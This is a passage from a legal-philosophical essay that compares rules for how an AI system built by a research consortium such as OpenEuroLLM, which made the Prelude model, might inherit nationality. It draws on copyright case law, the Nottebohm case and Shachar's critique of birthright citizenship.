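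The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rough test, such a company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

Prelude shows how large a modification that is. It has about 9.1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and its makers trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter per token:

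6 × (9.1 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is about 1.8 × 10²³, so a company would have to train Prelude on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens to become a provider under this test. The threshold means small firms don't have to document a model they have only adapted.

The one-third test would be a poor way to decide who made a person. OpenEuroLLM plans to release a version of Prelude that can follow instructions. Such training usually takes a small fraction of the original computing power, yet it can change a model's behaviour more than trillions of extra tokens would. If a future system acquired the qualities of a person at that stage, the test could exclude the lab responsible.

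American copyright law uses control to choose among collaborators. In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a federal appeals court considered Jefri Aalmuhammed's claim to be a co-author of Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*. Aalmuhammed, an expert on Islam, had suggested extensive script changes, created at least two scenes, translated Arabic for the subtitles and advised actors on set. The film credited him as a technical consultant.

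The court accepted that Aalmuhammed had made substantial and valuable contributions, but held that this did not make him an author of the whole film. It considered who controlled the work, whether the collaborators had shown that they intended to be co-authors, and whether the film's appeal depended on both contributions in a way nobody could separate. Control would often matter most, and Lee had been free to reject all of Aalmuhammed's suggestions. The judges also worried that artists would stop consulting other people if accepting a useful suggestion could mean losing sole ownership. They still let Aalmuhammed pursue a separate claim for payment.

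A control test might not identify a parent for OpenEuroLLM's models, because Hajič leads the project, a researcher in Turku leads the technical work, and other partners run the data and evaluation teams. In copyright law, a contributor who fails the test can still receive payment, but an AI system whose makers all failed it would have no nationality by descent.

The history of family law also makes the test suspect. In the nineteenth century, a test of legal control over a child would have selected the father in nearly every marriage, because the law gave him that control. The father-only rule would then have looked like a finding about who was in charge.

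Rules about liability and ownership can reasonably choose one party because the parties can usually adjust the result among themselves. A provider can share its costs with its partners by contract, and a producer can pay a consultant. But nationality exists for the benefit of the person who holds it. If a nationality law counts the wrong lab, the AI system bears the loss, even though it had no part in the labs' agreement.

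### How much a second creator helps

Counting a collaborator as a maker, like counting an engineer, gives the system a second route to a nationality, but most of that benefit can be lost if the same problem blocks both routes.

Suppose, for illustration, that each route fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. Now suppose that half of each route's failures have a shared cause, such as the loss of a training record that both labs need. The shared cause occurs 5% of the time and blocks both routes. In the other 95% of cases, each route fails separately with probability *q*, where:

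0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* ≈ 0.053

Both routes fail if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not occur and each fails separately:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

About 5.3% of systems therefore remain without a nationality, over five times as many as under independence.

| Creators that count | Left without a nationality if failures are independent | Left without one if a shared cause accounts for half |
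|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

When a shared cause can stop all of a system's creators from passing on nationality, adding a third creator does almost nothing to reduce the share of systems with no nationality. Removing the shared cause would reduce it much more. With two creators and only their separate failures remaining, the share would be about 0.3%.

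OpenEuroLLM has reduced one shared risk by publishing Prelude's code, training logs and intermediate versions, so no partner could block a claim by hiding them. But the logs do not establish which partner did the work, and the data for the final training phase is still to come, according to GeekRadar. A larger shared problem is that none of the nine countries treats an AI system as a person, so all 20 routes fail today.

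### Four rules for one system

The table compares four ways to settle the nationality of a system built by OpenEuroLLM, assuming that this obstacle has gone and that the nine countries recognise the system as a person.

| | Lead only | Either-creator | Strongest actual connection | No descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Czech | Up to nine | Disputed | None at first |
| Protection | One route, which may fail | Several routes | Depends on proof | Depends on a later grant |
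| Certainty | High if the lead is clear | Moderate | Low | High |
| Room for manipulation | Partners choose the lead | Partners add nominal members | Operators move the system | Little through the choice of creators |
| Fairness to collaborators | Poor | Good | Varies | Equal |

A lead-only rule is easy to apply when a public record names one coordinator. It is harder to apply to OpenEuroLLM, because a law that referred to the "lead" might also cover the Finnish co-lead. That company belongs to the American chip maker AMD, so a state that looked at ownership instead of registration might call it American.

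Partners could also choose their coordinator for its nationality. A project could appoint a small institute in a convenient country, do the real work elsewhere, and replace the institute after the system's date of birth. A consortium would need only its members' agreement to do this, while a company under an employer-only rule would need a subsidiary.

Leaving out collaborators is harder to defend than leaving out engineers. An employer has practical advantages over its engineers that Charles University does not have over the University of Oslo. The two universities are the same kind of institution, and either could have coordinated the project. In this respect, a lead-only rule is closer to the old preference for fathers, because it separates two similar contributors by a role that is a poor guide to their contributions.

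The lead-only rule is a much smaller insult to the partners than the father-only laws were to mothers, though. The partners accepted their roles for one project, and a university that follows in this project can lead the next, a chance the law didn't give mothers. Oslo's researchers can also get credit in other ways, such as authorship of the data report. The main objection to the lead-only rule is therefore the risk to the system, which would have no other route if the Czech one failed. Any systems it built might then inherit nothing from it.

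A legislature could adapt the Kenyan formula into an **either-creator rule**, which would count any creator who is a national. But an AI system may have hundreds of contributors, whereas a child usually has at most two legal parents. Prelude's design closely follows Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and some of Prelude's training data comes from collections that American organisations assembled. Few people would call those organisations Prelude's parents, but the legislature would need a reason to count only the 20 partners.

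Consortium membership is a simple boundary, but official lists can disagree about it. *OpenEuroLLM*, a page from the EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, names 19 organisations but leaves out the University of Helsinki. The omission would not affect this system's nationality, because Finland has three other partners. If Helsinki were the only Finnish partner, the omission could cast doubt on whether the system counts as Finnish.

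A minimum contribution would keep out members who joined only to pass on a nationality. It would have to count different kinds of work, since Oslo supplies expertise on data and Cineca supplies a computer. The conditions should also allow the partners to qualify together. A case described in a Boston Review essay on birthright citizenship shows why. A surrogate in England gave birth to the child of two married American men. The genetic father had not lived in the United States long enough as a citizen to pass on his citizenship. The other father had been a citizen from birth but had no genetic tie to the child. The State Department refused to recognise the child as a citizen, although the couple met both conditions between them. It changed its policy for married couples in 2021.

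A consortium could easily run into the same problem. If Italy required a creator to have both designed the system and trained it in Italy, Cineca might fail the first condition and Turku the second. Under a well-drafted either-creator rule, Italy would ask whether the project as a whole met the conditions and included an Italian partner.

Nine nationalities would still be a lot. The EU members among the nine share many rules, which limits conflicts, but each of the nine states could claim to protect the system in a dispute. A government might even place a national laboratory in foreign projects to gain that claim. The ranked rule proposed for employers and engineers would avoid most of these problems. The coordinator's nationality would come first, and a substantial collaborator's would apply if that nationality failed. Since the partners are so similar, the order would be a matter of convenience,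 and the collaborators could reasonably ask to choose it in advance.

Officials could ignore the creators' formal roles and look for the country with the **strongest actual connection** to the system. For OpenEuroLLM, several countries are plausible. The consortium trained Prelude in Italy, its technical lead is in Finland, and Germany has the most partners. About 80% of the training data is English, code and mathematics, so language does not determine the answer. The best answer might be "Europe", but the EU has no nationality of its own to give, because EU citizenship requires nationality of a member state.

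The International Court of Justice used a similar idea in the *Nottebohm* case of 1955. Friedrich Nottebohm, who was born German, had lived and done business in Guatemala for decades before he became a national of Liechtenstein. When Liechtenstein brought a claim against Guatemala on his behalf, the Court rejected it because his connection with Liechtenstein was too weak. The test was meant to identify a person's real ties, but Nottebohm had lost his German nationality by then, so no other state could bring the claim for him.

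The evidence for an AI system would also change over time, because the model's weights are free to download and copies could soon be running in dozens of countries. Actual connection is therefore more useful for granting a nationality later than for assigning one at birth. A robot that had worked in a Finnish hospital for ten years would have a much clearer claim than a model that finished training yesterday.

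The remaining option is for an AI system to inherit no nationality from its makers and for states to grant nationality to systems individually. This treats all collaborators equally, removes the reason to choose a coordinator for its nationality, and stops a company from creating voters by copying a system.

The drawback is that the system would start out stateless. This might harm it less than it would a human baby, because an AI system might mainly need protection from deletion or mistreatment. A country could give that protection to every qualifying system in its territory, whatever its nationality. Without it, a system whose makers wanted to delete it might not survive long enough to apply for nationality. The no-descent rule is therefore attractive only where basic protection does not depend on nationality.

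### Shachar's objection to inherited citizenship

The first three rules, apart from the connection test, are based on the assumption that creators are a proper source of nationality, but they differ on which creators count. In *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar challenges inherited citizenship. She writes about human children, but her argument bears on any rule of descent.

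Shachar starts from the fact that citizenship greatly affects a child's safety, education and income, though no child has done anything to deserve their citizenship. She compares inherited citizenship with inherited property, especially the entail, an old legal device that kept land in one family for generations. Lawmakers came to see the entail as an unfair way to preserve privilege, but citizenship in a rich country still passes down in much the same way, and most people treat this as natural. Shachar applies the same criticism to nationality by birthplace, because nobody chooses where to be born either.

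She proposes a levy on the citizens of rich countries to improve the opportunities of children elsewhere, and a principle she calls *jus nexi*, under which citizenship would depend on a genuine connection to the society. Someone who had grown up without papers in a country would have a stronger claim to belong there than the distant descendant of an emigrant.

One reply is that an unearned advantage is not always unjust. Children also inherit a language, a family and a home without deserving them. On this view, the injustice is that too much depends on citizenship, and the remedy is to make less depend on it. Dimitry Kochenov, who shares much of Shachar's criticism, suggests something similar when he tells The MIT Press Reader that the EU shows non-discrimination by nationality can work. A Bulgarian can live and work in Ireland, a far richer country, without becoming an Irish citizen. Shachar's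 levy would also make less depend on citizenship without abolishing its inheritance, so someone who gives this reply disagrees with her more about what is unjust than about the remedy.

Critics also question the comparison with property, because an estate left to one heir cannot go to the others, while a state can accept another citizen without taking citizenship from anyone. This is true of the legal status but less convincing for the benefits, since a rich country's citizens use border controls to keep other people from sharing them.

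Another reply draws on the political theorist Rainer Bauböck, who has defended birthright citizenship as a way for self-governing communities to continue from one generation to the next. Birthright citizenship also protects children from birth, when they have had no time to form a connection with anything except their family. The essay in Boston Review, which adopts Shachar's principle, runs into this difficulty when it proposes that a baby's passport application include evidence of the parents' work and residence in the country. The child's citizenship would still come through its parents.

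One objection discussed in the essay is that officials would have to investigate people's private lives. The essay's reply is that they already do this to immigrants, and that everyone would now go through the same process. This would be more equal, but it would extend an intrusive procedure to millions of families who now avoid it. Parents without steady jobs, leases or documents would find it hardest to complete, and their children are among those most at risk of statelessness.

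These replies justify descent as a starting rule for human children, provided that people with real ties can also acquire citizenship later. They do not answer Shachar's complaint about inequality between countries. If she is right about that, letting mothers pass on nationality did not make inheritance fair, since a child with two parents from a poor country gained nothing from the reform. The reform still removed a separate injustice, because a country that lets fathers pass on a valuable status has no good reason to deny this to mothers, even if it should also share the status more widely.

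The replies are weaker when the parent is a lab. An AI system can stay with Charles University as it develops without sharing its nationality, and a research consortium is not a political community trying to survive into the next generation. Protection at birth is still a good reason for some automatic rule, but a country could protect the system because it was running there. Giving Oslo, Turku and Prague equal standing as creators would remove the unfairness between them, but it would not explain why a grant agreement should decide where an AI system belongs.
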